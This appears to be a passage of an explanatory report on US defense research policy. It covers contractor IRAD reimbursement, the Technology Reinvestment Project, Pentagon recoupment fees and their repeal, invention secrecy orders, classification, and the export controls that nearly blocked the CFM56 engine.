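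Auditors rarely stop the payments. In reviews of overhead forecasts completed between October 2014 and February 2020, Pentagon staff questioned about $630 million of $14.4 billion in proposed IRAD costs and eventually removed $202 million, or 1.4 percent. Firms often resolved questions by supplying more documents. Auditors could refuse few projects because the test was "potential interest" and industrial competitiveness counted as an interest, though the low rejection rate could also mean that contractors follow the rules carefully. The figures exclude later audits of what firms actually spent.

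GAO recommended that the Pentagon review contractors' projects every year when planning its own research. The Pentagon agreed, but in GAO's latest update, from July 2023, officials were still promising to revise the instruction.

### A hidden subsidy or an ordinary business cost?

Critics can fairly call IRAD a hidden subsidy. The Pentagon pays for research it did not order, and the firm keeps the results. The money comes out of the firm's contracts, including production contracts, so it is not a separate item in the research budget. The European side made a similar complaint about payments to Boeing at the World Trade Organization.

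The contractor can have a large advantage over a commercial rival. Suppose a new sensor would cost $10 million to develop and bring in $7 million from private customers after production costs. A purely commercial company would lose $3 million, so it would not develop the sensor. The contractor in the example gets back $6 million through its cost-type contracts, pays the other $4 million itself, and makes a $3 million profit.

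Contractors reply that every customer pays for its suppliers' research. Nunn and colleagues compare the Pentagon to an airline that buys a jet at a price that helps to fund the next one, which is not considered a subsidy. In a commercial sale, the seller includes its research in the price, and the buyer can accept or refuse that price. The Pentagon often pays according to cost instead, so if it refused to count research, a firm that worked only for the Pentagon would have no way to recover the expense. Nunn and colleagues also estimate that defense firms spent about 3 percent of sales on IRAD and bidding in the mid-1990s, less than the roughly 3.6 percent that American commercial firms spent on research they paid for themselves.

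Firms also have reasons to limit what they charge. Charging more IRAD raises their overhead, which makes their next bid less competitive. According to Gansler and Lucyshyn, some firms prefer to pay for research entirely themselves because they want full control of the results and worry about export controls, reporting and government claims on their intellectual property. But competition is a weaker restraint when only two or three firms can build a weapon, which has become more common since the mergers of the 1990s.

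The intended customer seems to matter most. When a firm that sells only to the Pentagon works on its next radar, IRAD is an ordinary cost of supplying radars. The Pentagon is subsidizing the firm or its private customers if it pays most of the cost of developing a sensor for them. The accounting standards should keep most research for private customers out of defense overhead if the firm has a separate commercial division. The hard cases are dual-use projects inside a single business unit, and GAO's data do not show how much of the $4 billion to $5 billion goes to them.

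### The Technology Reinvestment Project

In the 1990s the Pentagon also tried paying openly for dual-use products. The Technology Reinvestment Project grew out of a 1992 law meant to help the defense industry adjust to the end of the Cold War. The project began as seven programs, which also supported manufacturing education and advice to companies on new technology. In its main effort, the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency shared the cost of developing dual-use technology with groups of companies. The companies led the work and were supposed to develop military and commercial uses at the same time. The model was SEMATECH, a consortium formed in fiscal 1988 to improve semiconductor manufacturing.

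Supporters argued for this on military grounds, much as *Beyond Spinoff* does, saying that the Pentagon could get better technology at lower prices if military and civilian buyers used the same products. The Congressional Research Service's *DOD's Dual-Use Strategy* (1997) notes that the Pentagon was also buying less than before, so it might no longer be able to be the early customer that successful spinoffs had needed.

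Critics in Congress supported the goal of using more commercial technology but thought the project had strayed too far from the Pentagon's main job. Defense budgets were too small for everything the military wanted, and many members preferred to spend on traditional weapons development. Others doubted that any government agency could pick commercial technologies well. The Clinton White House strengthened both objections by presenting dual-use technology as part of its economic policy, which led some people to suspect that the defense budget was paying for an industrial program. Congress eliminated the project in fiscal 1996.

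Contractors gained the right to recover their IRAD costs in full at about the same time, while the official list of purposes still included dual-use technology and industrial competitiveness. Congress had ended the Technology Reinvestment Project, which was open, and kept IRAD, which was less visible. There is a reasonable case for treating them differently, since under IRAD the firm chooses the technology and puts in some of its own money. But the Technology Reinvestment Project also required companies to share the cost, and it let Congress see what it was buying. IRAD probably survived in part because it looked like an accounting rule and because contractors would have fought to keep it.

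The Pentagon proposed two replacements for fiscal 1997, one to develop dual-use technology and the other to put commercial products into military systems. Both were tied more closely to specific military needs, and Congress gave them less money than the administration requested. By July 1997 the administration planned to end the separate account and leave dual-use projects to the managers of ordinary research programs, many of whom were reluctant to start any.

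## How the Pentagon charged contractors for commercial sales, and why it stopped

Until 1992, contractors usually owed the Pentagon a fee for each unit they sold to anyone but the US government if the product had been developed with defense money. The practice, which officials called recoupment, recovered part of the government's nonrecurring costs, meaning one-time costs such as design, testing and special tooling.

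The fee applied to civilian spinoffs as well as weapons. It raised little money, and the Pentagon often did not know who owed it.

### How the Pentagon calculated the fee

The main formula covered "major defense equipment", meaning significant combat equipment that had cost more than $50 million to develop or more than $200 million to produce:

fee per unit = (nonrecurring development cost + nonrecurring production cost) ÷ total expected units × share in common with the military item

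The total includes every unit already built or planned, for American forces or other buyers. GAO's *Foreign Military Sales* (2018) gives the example of an Air Force sensor with $660 million in nonrecurring costs and an expected total of 250,000 units. Dividing the costs by the number of units gives $2,640 per sensor, so a buyer of ten would pay $26,400 toward those costs.

The last term matters for spinoffs because they are rarely exact copies. Contractors owed the full fee on a product that was at least 90 percent the same as the military item, and a proportionate part of the fee on anything less similar. The Department of Defense Inspector General's *Collection of Nonrecurring Costs from DoD Contractors for Commercial Sales* (1990), an audit of four Army contractors, shows how this worked for Sanders Associates, which made a device to protect aircraft from heat-seeking missiles. The fee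 on the Army's version was $608. Sanders sold two other versions, which an Army official judged to be about 80 and 70 percent the same, so the company owed $486.40 and $425.60 on them.

For minor equipment, contractors paid a flat 5 percent of the Pentagon's current price for the military item. If the Army paid $10,000 for a radio, the contractor owed $500 for each one it sold elsewhere.

The formula left out much of what a contractor can gain from a program. The charge was a share of what the Pentagon had spent on a particular item, based on how closely the new product resembled it. A firm that put the same engineers to work on a new design would have owed little or nothing. Under these rules, Boeing might have owed something for 707 parts that matched the tanker's, in addition to what it paid to use the tooling, but probably nothing for what its designers had learned from the B-47 bomber.

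### What Boeing paid on the Chinook

In 1971 the Army set a $100,000 fee on the CH-47 Chinook, a large transport helicopter made by Boeing. Boeing owed $93,600, and the maker of the two engines owed the rest. From July 1980 to November 1989, Boeing delivered 36 Chinooks to commercial customers, a term the auditors used to include foreign armies that bought directly from the company.

Boeing paid $3,088,800 on the 36 helicopters, $280,800 less than 36 full fees. It paid the full $93,600 on each of 30 helicopters and half that on each of the other six, because the Pentagon had waived half the fee for the Spanish Army. The discount was unrelated to differences between the models.

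Army officials estimated that one of the two models Boeing sold was 95 percent the same as the Army's current Chinook, excluding electronics, and that the other, the Model 234, was 85 percent the same. Under the Inspector General's reading of the rule, Boeing should have owed only 85 percent of the fee on each of the seven Model 234s, or $79,560 each. Boeing may therefore have overpaid by about $98,000.

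The Army lost far more by leaving the fee at its 1971 level. It told Boeing in 1978 that the fee would probably go up, then proposed $159,759 in 1980 and $260,047 in 1987. The Defense Security Assistance Agency, which had to approve such fees, accepted neither figure. At the proposed rates, Boeing would have owed another $2.4 million, or 78 percent more than it paid. The agency wanted the Army to start with the cost of the original helicopter and add the cost of turning it into the current model. Nearly twenty years after the Army set the fee, Army officials were unsure which cost records still existed or where to find them.

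### Estimates that officials rarely corrected

The Chinook was not unusual. GAO's *Nonrecurring Costs* (1986) examined the fees on six major weapon systems and found every one too high or too low. It also found that the Pentagon had revised the fees on only 5 of 248 items since 1982.

Part of the problem was that the formula required a forecast of how many units the Pentagon and all other buyers would ever purchase. The Army originally expected a total of 8,900 Bradley fighting vehicles, including 983 for foreign governments. It later cut its own requirement by 925. Officials then raised the forecast of foreign sales to 1,916, which kept the total at 8,900, even though no foreign government had yet bought a Bradley. A forecast that is too high spreads the cost over vehicles no one will build, so each buyer pays too little. The fee on the M1 tank, by contrast, was too high because it included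 $100 million for improvements the Army no longer planned to make.

Pentagon policy was to revise a fee only if it would change by at least 30 percent. Officials worried that frequent corrections would lead buyers to challenge all the fees, including ones they had already paid.

GAO suggested charging a flat percentage of the price instead. France, Germany and the United Kingdom generally charged 2, 5 and 7.5 percent on their own military exports, and GAO calculated that about 5 percent would have brought in as much as the American formula did. The Pentagon kept the formula because it thought the law required each buyer to pay a share of the cost of the particular weapon it bought.

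A flat rate would have shifted much of the burden from some weapons to others. GAO's *Military Exports* (1995) compares the fees on 68 weapons and finds that they averaged 5.18 percent of the weapon's cost but ranged from 0.07 to 15.95 percent. Even so, a flat rate that is wrong for some products may be better than a complicated one that is also wrong and takes years to correct.

### Finding the sales

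When a contractor sold directly to a private customer or a foreign government, the Pentagon was not a party to the sale and might never learn of it. The Army relied on export licenses to identify these sales, the Navy had no formal system, and the Air Force relied on contractors to report them. For GAO's *Cost Recovery* (1986), auditors sampled 889 export licenses for military goods and asked the services which sales should have carried a fee. The services identified 46, including 44 they had not known about until the auditors asked.

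Contractors had nevertheless paid most of what they owed. The auditors traced shipments under 63 licenses, with fees of $7.1 million. The services and the contractors agreed that the contractors had paid $3.4 million. The contractors said they had paid another $3.4 million. The services at first had no record of this, but the auditors or the Pentagon later confirmed most of those payments. The sums in dispute came to about $215,000. In about half of the disputed cases, contractors denied owing anything, for example because they had developed the product at their own expense.

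This is a better result than one would expect from an honor system, but the auditors' method could not detect sales within the United States or to Canada, which needed no export license. A contractor that sold a civilian version of a military product to American customers was therefore the least likely to attract attention. The auditors also found a much larger dispute, not included in this total, over the CFM56, a civilian jet engine derived from a bomber's engine, in which $80 million could be at stake.

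Four years later, the Inspector General found that the fee was not always collected even when a contractor reported its sales. Saco Defense sold 5,252 machine guns between 1981 and 1989 and sent the Army monthly letters listing the customers and serial numbers. It owed $32 for each M60 and $1.82 for each M2, or about $106,500 in total after reductions for modified models. The Army never asked for the money. Its contracting staff did not know the fees existed, although two Pentagon manuals listed them.

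Sanders did not report 69 sales to the Army because it believed it owed a fee only on exact copies of the military device. The Army did not set the fee until October 1988, by which time Sanders had sold 61 of the devices, but the auditors thought it should pay for all 69, a total of $31,798.

Boeing and the engine maker Textron Lycoming did report their sales, although they sometimes paid late. Pentagon policy required payment within 30 days of delivery, but an Army contract with Boeing allowed at least 90 days after the customer's final payment.

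The officials who had to do this work also had little to gain from it. Contractors' payments went to the Treasury, and the Army could not spend them unless Congress appropriated the money, so collecting $106,500 from Saco would not have added to the Army's budget. In May 1989 the Pentagon introduced better procedures, including a central office to track the fees and an annual statement from each contractor that it had reported all its sales. About three years later, the Pentagon gave up most of the fees.

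### How much the fees raised

The Pentagon collected $129 million in recoupment fees in fiscal 1988, less than half of one percent of the more than $30 billion a year it was then spending on research and development. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the Pentagon could charge fees only on weapons that had an outside buyer, and most never do. A typical fee was about 5 percent of the price, which was enough for the buyer to notice.

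The $129 million also includes fees on foreign military sales, in which the Pentagon sells the equipment to a foreign government. Fees on direct commercial sales, which contractors make themselves, made up about 40 percent of the total from fiscal 1990 through 1992, or $222.1 million. If the share was similar in 1988, contractors paid roughly $50 million in fees on their own sales that year.

Much of that probably came from weapons, since missiles that a contractor sold directly to a foreign army also counted as "commercial" sales. The amount that came from civilian products is unknown. When the Department of Defense abolished the fee on them, it acknowledged that it had no data to estimate the lost revenue.

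### From the 1967 policy to the 1992 repeal

In 1967, the Pentagon began charging foreign governments a share of nonrecurring costs. Congress required this in the Arms Export Control Act of 1976, partly to limit arms sales and partly to control American costs. But the law covered only major equipment that the Pentagon sold to foreign governments. The fees on contractors' own sales and on minor equipment remained Pentagon policy, so the Pentagon could end them without asking Congress.

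On June 26, 1992, the deputy secretary of defense signed a new directive that limited recoupment fees to major defense equipment, according to the notice *Nonrecurring Cost (NC) Recoupment Charge Policy Change*. An interim rule, the Department of Defense's *Recoupment of Nonrecurring Costs on Sales or Licensing of U.S. Items* (1992), put the change into effect. It ended fees on all nonmilitary products, "including spinoffs and derivatives of military products". Contractors could also ask the Pentagon to renegotiate fees in contracts they had already signed.

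At the same time, the Department of Defense proposed dropping the remaining fees on contractors' own sales of major weapons, and it canceled them later that year. The first Bush administration also planned to ask Congress to repeal the legal requirement to charge fees on foreign military sales.

The Pentagon's official reason for dropping the fees was competitiveness. It argued that they imposed "a financial and administrative burden on U.S. industry", and that without them American firms could sell more and spread their costs over more units. The timing suggests a broader change of attitude as the Cold War ended and weapons orders fell. About six months earlier, Congress had abolished the ceilings on how much contractors could charge the Pentagon for their independent research.

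There is little evidence that the fees did much harm. The United States became the world's largest arms exporter in 1990, while the fees were still in force, and by 1995 it had almost half the market. This growth does not rule out lost sales, because the collapse of the Soviet Union had removed the country's main competitor. But European governments charged their own buyers similar percentages, so the burden was not unique to American firms. There seem to be no figures on how many sales of civilian spinoffs the fees prevented.

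### The charge on foreign military sales

The Clinton administration asked Congress in 1995 to repeal the charge on foreign military sales, but the next year Congress kept it and made it much easier to waive. The Pentagon could already waive the charge to help NATO members and a few other allies use the same equipment as American forces. From 1996 it could also do so for any country if the charge would probably lose the sale, or if the sale would save the United States enough money to offset the lost fee.

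In fiscal 1994, before the 1996 change, the Pentagon collected $181 million in charges and waived $273 million, according to GAO. Most of the waivers were for missiles and other equipment for Norway and Turkey.

The Pentagon also failed to collect fees that buyers had already paid. Foreign governments pay in advance into a trust fund, and the Pentagon is supposed to transfer the fee to the Treasury as it delivers the equipment. GAO's *Foreign Military Sales* (1998) identifies at least $183 million in fees that the Air Force and Navy had not transferred for equipment they had delivered. South Korea had received 48 F-16 fighters by November 1995, at a fee of about $1 million each, but nearly $49 million was still in its account in May 1998 because an official had not filed the delivery reports, and he could not explain why. If the Pentagon closed a sales case without noticing the missed transfer,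 the money would eventually go back to the buyer.

By the 2010s, waivers had become almost automatic. From fiscal 2012 to 2017, the Pentagon approved 810 of 813 requests, worth nearly $16 billion, and collected about $106 million in charges. The $16 billion is a maximum, because buyers often order less than they planned. In 2013, for example, the Pentagon approved a waiver of up to $799 million for 768 Patriot missiles, but the buyer cut its order to 248, which reduced the estimated waiver to $258 million. Some of the $106 million may have come from earlier sales. Even if buyers used only a third of the waivers' total value, the Pentagon would have collected about 2% of the charges due before waivers.

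The requests came in two main kinds:

| Reason for the waiver | Requests | Approved | Value approved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Using the same equipment as allies | 471 | 471 | $6.7 billion |
| Avoiding the loss of a sale | 340 | 338 | almost $9.2 billion |

The other two requests claimed savings for the US government, and the Pentagon approved one of them, for $460,000.

Nearly all the waivers for lost sales, by value, went to countries in the Middle East. GAO examined 18 of the requests for these waivers and found that none gave details of a competing offer or a limit on the buyer's budget. Officials told GAO they could not easily have checked such details anyway. They also feared that a refusal could damage relations with the buyer, because foreign governments had come to expect a waiver.

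The review was slow even though the result was nearly certain. In the requests GAO sampled, the military service took an average of about 270 days to endorse a waiver before sending it on, and as many as 12 offices could be involved. One request to waive just under $12,000 took 159 days.

The Department of Defense's *Recoupment of Nonrecurring Costs (NCs) on Sales of U.S. Items* (2013), a directive last amended in 2018, limits the charge to what "an Act of Congress" requires. The Pentagon thus no longer treated the charge as something it wanted to collect, only as a legal obligation.

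### Arguments for and against charging

Supporters of recoupment argue that taxpayers should not pay to develop a product that a private firm then sells for its own profit. A fee also makes competition fairer for rivals that paid for their own development. Some of the supporters whom GAO interviewed in 1995 favored fees because higher prices might discourage arms sales, a reason that does not apply to civilian products such as airliners and weather radars.

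Contractors reply that the Pentagon would have developed the weapon anyway, so another buyer costs it nothing. They add that a lost sale can cost the Pentagon money, because exports help cover a factory's fixed costs. This is a good argument, but it depends on how likely the fee is to prevent a sale.

Suppose the Pentagon is buying 100 aircraft from a factory with $200 million in fixed costs, and a foreign air force wants 20 more at $20 million each. If the sale goes ahead without a fee, the fixed costs are spread over 120 aircraft, which saves the Pentagon about $33 million. A 5 percent fee would raise another $20 million, so the Pentagon would gain $53 million if the buyer accepted the fee and nothing if the buyer went elsewhere. Charging is therefore better unless the fee has more than about a 37 percent chance of losing the sale.

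A 5 percent price increase is usually less risky than that, although it could decide a close competition. The Pentagon also gains less from exports if it has stopped buying the product. When Boeing was selling Chinooks abroad in the 1980s, the Army was converting old ones rather than ordering new ones, so more exports could not have reduced the price of new Army helicopters. A rule that waives the fee in 99 percent of cases is hard to justify on these grounds.

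The fee goes to the Treasury, while a military service keeps the savings from lower prices on its own orders. The service therefore does best by always waiving the fee, even when the government as a whole would do better to charge it.

Charging for civilian spinoffs is harder to justify in practice than in principle. The civilian product often differs considerably from the military one, so officials have to estimate how much the two have in common, and the firm knows far more about this than they do. The firm may also have to spend heavily on redesign before it makes a sale. A fee makes most sense when the civilian product is nearly a copy of the military one, such as an engine that needs few changes, and when competitors had no comparable help from the government.

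### The proposal to take half of university patent profits

In September 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Axios that taxpayers should get half the profit from university patents that result from federally funded research. The Commerce Department had raised the possibility in a funding announcement and threatened to take control of Harvard's patents, Zhang (2025) reported for the American Institute of Physics. Lutnick wanted to begin with a few universities and then reach a "master deal", according to Zhang and McKenzie (2025) in *FYI science policy briefs*. They note that this would seemingly violate the Bayh-Dole Act, the 1980 law that lets universities own such patents.

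Lutnick's proposal resembles a "payback" provision that Congress removed from early drafts of the 1980 Bayh-Dole Act, according to the Bayh-Dole Coalition's *Impacts of Proposed Patent Royalty Tax* (2025). The coalition, which exists to defend the law, argues that most university licensing offices already lose money and would have to cut back. The Association of American Universities' *Protect Bayh-Dole* (2025) calls the proposal a 50 percent "innovation tax" on licensing revenue.

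If most licensing offices do lose money, a half share of their overall profit would be nothing, and a half share of their revenue would increase their losses. Either way, the proposal would raise little by federal standards. Insight Into Academia's *Patent Proposal Could Undermine University Innovation, Experts Warn* cites an ITIF estimate that a half share would come to $1.35 billion, less than the government spends on Social Security in half a day.

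Lutnick later softened his position. In February 2026 he told Senator Chris Coons that he would not "harm innovation" with the proposal, according to a headline collected in UC Irvine's *Fed Update* (2026). When GAO (2026) reviewed the system that year, universities and other recipients of federal research money could still own and profit from their inventions. But the argument has continued. In October, *Abandoning Bayh-Dole Endangers U.S. Innovation* (Allen, 2026) strongly opposed suggestions that the government should manage the research it funds like a venture capital fund.

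These proposals revive the main argument for recoupment, that the public should share in the return on research it paid for. But a share of profits would take less from marginal products than the old fee did, and more from successful ones. Suppose the Pentagon's formula gives a fee of $10,000 per unit. A firm that makes only $5,000 on each unit before the fee would have to raise its price or drop the product, whereas a half share of the profit would take $2,500 and leave the product worth selling. If the firm makes $50,000 on each unit, the fee still takes $10,000, but the half share takes $25,000. A profit share could also bring in more than the government spent on the research, while the 2013 directive requires the Pentagon to stop charging once it has recovered its costs.

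A profit share is also hard to collect, because someone has to decide how much of a product's profit comes from the patent. This is easier for a university that licenses a single invention than for a company like Boeing, which might use a patented invention in one part of an airliner. Lutnick's proposal was aimed at universities and would not have restored the fees that defense contractors stopped paying in 1992.

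## How secrecy orders, classification and export controls block commercial use

The US government has three tools that can stop a contractor from selling a spinoff, whereas a recoupment fee only made the spinoff more expensive. A secrecy order forbids an inventor from disclosing what is in a patent application. Classification restricts government information to people with a security clearance. Export controls require a firm to get a license before it sends certain products or technical data abroad, which can ruin a product that depends on foreign customers or partners.

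### From patent application to secrecy order

Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, patent office staff screen new applications against a list of sensitive subjects. The current list is secret. *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete* (Nestor, 2026) describes a 1971 version that includes inflatable boats and solar generators as well as chemical warfare agents.

The test for a secrecy order depends on whether the government has a stake in the invention. According to the U.S. Code's *Secrecy of certain inventions and withholding of patent*, if the government has a "property interest", the agency concerned only has to decide that publication *might* harm national security. Inventions made under defense contracts probably meet this condition because the government has a license to them. For a purely private invention, the patent office shows the application to the defense agencies, and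 one of them has to decide that disclosure *would* harm national security. In both cases, the commissioner of patents must then issue the order and withhold the patent.

Under a secrecy order, the patent office examines the application until it is ready for approval, then stops. An inventor who discloses the invention or files abroad without permission can lose the patent and any claim against the government, and risks up to two years in prison.

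USPTO's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2025), a notice from the patent office, describes three types of order:

- The first is meant to prevent unlawful exports while allowing the widest possible use of the invention, and it permits filing in certain foreign countries.
- The second applies to classified information, which the applicant has to protect like any other classified material.
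- The third is a general order for cases that fit neither of the others, including orders from agencies outside the Defense Department.

A contractor under the first type may still be able to sell the product to American customers, but under the second type it can hardly have a commercial product.

An order lasts one year, but the patent office must renew it whenever the agency decides that the national interest still requires secrecy. There is no limit on renewals. The inventor can ask for permission to disclose the invention to particular people, petition the office to lift the order, and appeal to the Secretary of Commerce. The patent office expects only about 20 petitions a year to disclose an invention or modify an order, and five to lift one. Nestor points out that inventors may not know why an agency chose their application, which makes it hard to argue that the agency was wrong.

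### How many orders are in force

The patent office's figures appear in the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity*:

| Fiscal year | In force at year's end | New | Rescinded | New orders on private inventors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2020 | 5,915 | 45 | 8 | 21 |
| 2021 | 5,976 | 61 | 0 | 29 |
| 2022 | 6,057 | 87 | 6 | 1 |
| 2023 | 6,155 | 125 | 27 | 25 |
| 2024 | 6,471 | 356 | 40 | 0 |

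New secrecy orders rose almost eightfold in four years, to 356 in 2024. The Navy and Air Force requested 281 of the 356, and 145 were the milder, export-control type. Over the five years, private inventors received 76 of the 674 new orders, about 11 percent. Most of the others covered inventions by government employees or contractors. For fiscal 2025, a speaker in the video *Your patent sucks* gives figures of 6,543 orders in force and 18 on private inventors.

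Secrecy orders are still rare. According to a court filing described in IPWatchdog's *Patent Examiners’ Union Moves to Enjoin Trump from Barring Membership* (2025), about 50 of the 600,000 applications the patent office receives each year are placed under secrecy orders. That figure is far too low for 2024, but even 356 orders would be only about one in 1,700 applications.

The office seldom lifts an order. It rescinded 81 in five years, about 16 a year, while roughly 6,000 were in force.

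### The inventor's claim for compensation

An inventor can claim compensation for the damage a secrecy order causes and for the government's use of the invention. The inventor applies to the agency that requested secrecy. Claims can be made once the patent office says it would approve the application but for the order, and until six years after the patent issues. If the inventor and the agency cannot agree on an amount, the agency may pay up to 75 percent of what it considers fair, and the inventor can sue for more. An inventor who has made no earlier claim can sue in the Court of Federal Claims once the patent issues, according to PolicyRisk's *Title 35, §183*.

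A House committee concluded in 1980 that the right to compensation was "more illusory than real", as Nestor notes. The Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy* describes one of the few cases with a public outcome, in which two inventors sued the Air Force in 2014 and settled the next year for $63,000.

A defense contractor can usually claim even less compensation. The government has a license to the invention, so it owes nothing for using it. The contractor would have to show that it lost private sales, which is difficult when potential customers were not allowed to know about the product.

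### What secrecy cost in World War II

The best evidence on the harm from secrecy orders comes from the much larger World War II program. The patent office issued about 11,200 orders during the war, covering roughly one application in 25. At the program's height, it issued orders on more than half of all applications in fields such as radar and synthetic rubber. It lifted nearly all the orders on November 30, 1945, keeping those on atomic energy and a few other subjects.

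The economist Daniel Gross examined the effects in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (2022). He identified 8,475 of the secret applications in government archives, of which 6,353 had become patents by 1979. His comparison group was 13,131 patents that officials had considered for secrecy but left open. He excluded patents from the atomic bomb project because they stayed secret much longer.

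Officials tended to choose important inventions to keep secret. The secret patents eventually received more than one and a half times as many citations as typical patents from the same field and year, so comparing them directly with open patents would hide any harm from secrecy. Gross instead compared patents that had been secret for different lengths of time before the mass release in 1945. An invention from 1940 could have been secret for five years, while one from early 1945 was secret for only a few months. If secrecy discouraged later inventors, the 1940 inventions should have done worse than the 1945 ones, relative to open patents of the same age.

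Among firms that had no contracts with OSRD, the wartime research office, secret patents filed in 1945 were about 13 percentage points more likely to be cited than those filed in 1940, after adjusting for the difference among open patents. Firms with OSRD contracts showed no such pattern, nor did patents that officials had considered for secrecy but left open. The gap came mainly from citations by inventions filed three or four years later and then faded, which suggests that secrecy delayed follow-on work but did not permanently prevent it. Citation records begin only in 1947, so any earlier follow-on work is missing.

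To look for effects of secrecy on sales, Gross searched five Du Pont product catalogs, from 1938 to 1955–56, for 572 new chemical terms from wartime patent titles. A typical catalog contained about 10 percent of the terms from patents that officials had never considered for secrecy. The 1944 and 1946 catalogs contained almost none of the terms from secret patents. By 1949 the difference was gone. This fits a temporary ban on sales, but the test covers one company in one industry, and other chemicals may have served the same customers in the meantime.

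Secrecy also seems to have driven some firms out of the affected fields. Gross estimates that a firm whose wartime applications in a field had all become secret was 27 percentage points less likely to patent there in the late 1940s than a similar firm with almost no secret applications. The effect lasted through 1960. Some of these firms may have kept inventing but stopped filing patents. Gross doubts that this explains most of the result, because small firms reacted more strongly, even though large ones should find it easier to rely on trade secrets.

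The drop in the late 1940s was 40 points for firms without OSRD contracts. Gross found no clear effect for OSRD contractors, although the estimate is imprecise. Contractors had the government as a customer, and they could get permission to show secret inventions to their suppliers. The companies best placed to produce spinoffs may therefore have lost the least. Even so, Vannevar Bush, the head of OSRD, reported that contractors feared foreign companies would reach the world market first. National Cash Register faced losing its British rights to an invention because a US secrecy order kept it from pursuing the patent there.

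The secrecy program apparently kept inventions out of public view. New technical terms from secret patents did not become much more common in other patents and in books until 1945, when the secrecy orders ended. This cannot show whether the enemy learned about the inventions anyway, because spies would not have published what they found.

*Do patents enable disclosure?* (de Rassenfosse, Pellegrino and Raiteri, 2024) finds greater harm from more recent secrecy orders. The economists started with 2,542 patents filed between 1982 and 2000 that had once been secret. Nobody can cite a secret patent, so they looked at the older, public patents on which the secret ones had built. They compared 1,313 of these with 3,176 similar patents that had led to open inventions. While a secrecy order was in force, later inventions building on the older patent arrived about 40 percent more slowly, and the shortfall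 continued after the order ended.

Some of the missing inventions may have been secret, or companies may have kept them out of the patent system. De Rassenfosse and colleagues found a similar decline among companies outside the defense industry, so these reasons are less likely to be the whole explanation. The orders in the sample lasted 4.1 years on average, but the sample excludes the thousands still in force. Those could do more harm, or they could cover weapons with no commercial use.

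### How a contract becomes classified

A secrecy order can reach only an invention that someone tries to patent. Classification can apply from the first day of a contract.

A classified defense contract comes with a form that gives the level of secrecy and refers the contractor to a classification guide, which covers the program item by item. For a new military radar, the guide might leave the program's existence unclassified but classify the radar's range as Secret and its method of resisting jamming as Top Secret. The contractor's staff mark each drawing and report accordingly. Employees can read one only if they have a clearance at that level and a reason to know the contents.

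Suppose an engineer moves from this radar to a civilian weather radar. She may use her general skill in designing receivers and anything in the open literature, but not the anti-jamming method. She also may not tell her new colleagues that a design fails if she knows this only from classified tests. Her duty to protect the information continues after the contract ends and after she leaves the company.

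It is hard to separate employees' general skills from the secrets they learned on a program, and disclosing those secrets can be a crime, so a cautious company may keep its military and civilian teams apart. The civilian teams then cannot draw on the military teams' experience, which is often the most valuable thing a contractor gains from a program. There is no good estimate of how many products this has prevented, partly because the people who could estimate it are not allowed to describe the technology.

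How much classification limits commercial use depends on what the classification guide covers. Jay Forrester published the principle of SAGE's core memory in a physics journal in 1951, so IBM could use it commercially while the Air Force kept the details of its defenses secret.

### The decision to leave the transistor open

John Bardeen and Walter Brattain built the first transistor at Bell Laboratories, the research arm of AT&T, in December 1947. It could do the work of a vacuum tube in a fraction of the space and with much less power, so its military value was obvious. Bell showed it to military officials shortly before announcing it on June 30, 1948, and worried that the officials would classify it.

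AT&T had paid for the transistor research, so no defense contract made the results secret. But the government could still have restricted the transistor with a secrecy order, because the patent office kept its wartime power to issue them until 1952. The military chose not to restrict it, although it later kept some of its own uses secret.

In 1952 Bell held a course on making transistors for about 40 companies, some of them foreign, that had each paid $25,000 toward a license. One was Texas Instruments, where Jack Kilby built an integrated circuit six years later. The Pentagon eventually bought better electronics from this industry, which probably would have grown more slowly if the transistor had been kept secret.

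Openness also helped foreign competitors. The company that became Sony licensed the transistor and was selling transistor radios by 1955. Classification might have delayed such rivals, but probably not for long. Two German physicists working for a Westinghouse subsidiary in France had independently built a similar device by mid-1948.

### How the 1954 Act opened nuclear power to contractors

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made nearly all information about nuclear weapons, nuclear fuel and reactor power secret as soon as anyone produced it, even if no official had classified it. It also allowed only the government to own nuclear fuel and the plants that made it. General Electric and Westinghouse worked on naval reactors for the Atomic Energy Commission, but they could not build a commercial business on what they learned.

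The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 allowed private companies to own and operate reactors under licenses from the Atomic Energy Commission. It let firms apply for access to secret data they needed for civilian work and allowed patents on civilian nuclear inventions. The government kept control of weapons information and continued to own the fuel, which it leased to reactor operators until Congress allowed private ownership in 1964.

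President Eisenhower had warned Congress that the few companies already working for the AEC could gain a patent monopoly. The Act therefore let the AEC require the owners of important nuclear patents to license them to others during the first years. But a license did not give other companies the experience that the AEC's contractors already had. Westinghouse adapted its naval work to build the reactor at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, which began supplying electricity in 1957. General Electric built a privately financed plant near Chicago that opened in 1960. These two led the American market, and the other two main suppliers, Babcock & Wilcox and Combustion Engineering, had also worked on the Navy's reactors.

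The 1954 Act thus produced a spinoff industry, but mostly for companies that had worked in the secret program. Two of them, General Electric and Westinghouse, still lost heavily in the 1960s on plants they had sold at fixed prices.

Opening the field also created a security risk. The Act allowed nuclear cooperation with other countries, and India later made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a research reactor that used American heavy water. The transistor also had military uses, but civilian reactor technology gave other governments a more direct route to a weapon they could not otherwise buy.

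### The CFM56 and the bomber engine

Export controls can stop a company from using its own technology even when it is not secret. The rules cover technical data as well as hardware, so sending a drawing to a foreign partner can require a license. The CFM56, which became one of the best-selling jet engines in history, almost failed because of export controls.

In November 1971, General Electric (GE) and the French state company Snecma agreed to develop an airliner engine with about ten tonnes of thrust, according to CFM International, the joint company they later formed. GE planned to supply the core, which compresses air, burns fuel in it, and extracts power from the hot gas. The core is usually the hardest part of a jet engine to develop. GE already had a suitable one in the F101, its engine for the Air Force's planned B-1 bomber. Snecma would supply other parts, including the large fan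 at the front.

The White House refused an export license in 1972. According to GE Aerospace's *'Bowled Over With A Feather'*, Treasury Secretary George Shultz objected that the deal would give a foreign government American-funded technology years before the B-1 entered service. The Pentagon also feared that the technology would reach the Soviet Union, according to FlightGlobal.

GE offered a compromise in early 1973. Peter Flanigan, Nixon's adviser on international economics, described the choice to the president before a summit in Iceland with French President Georges Pompidou, who had taken a personal interest in the engine. According to *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for International Economic Affairs (Flanigan)*, the State Department wanted to grant the license as GE had requested. The Pentagon wanted to postpone the decision and would have preferred an all-American engine.

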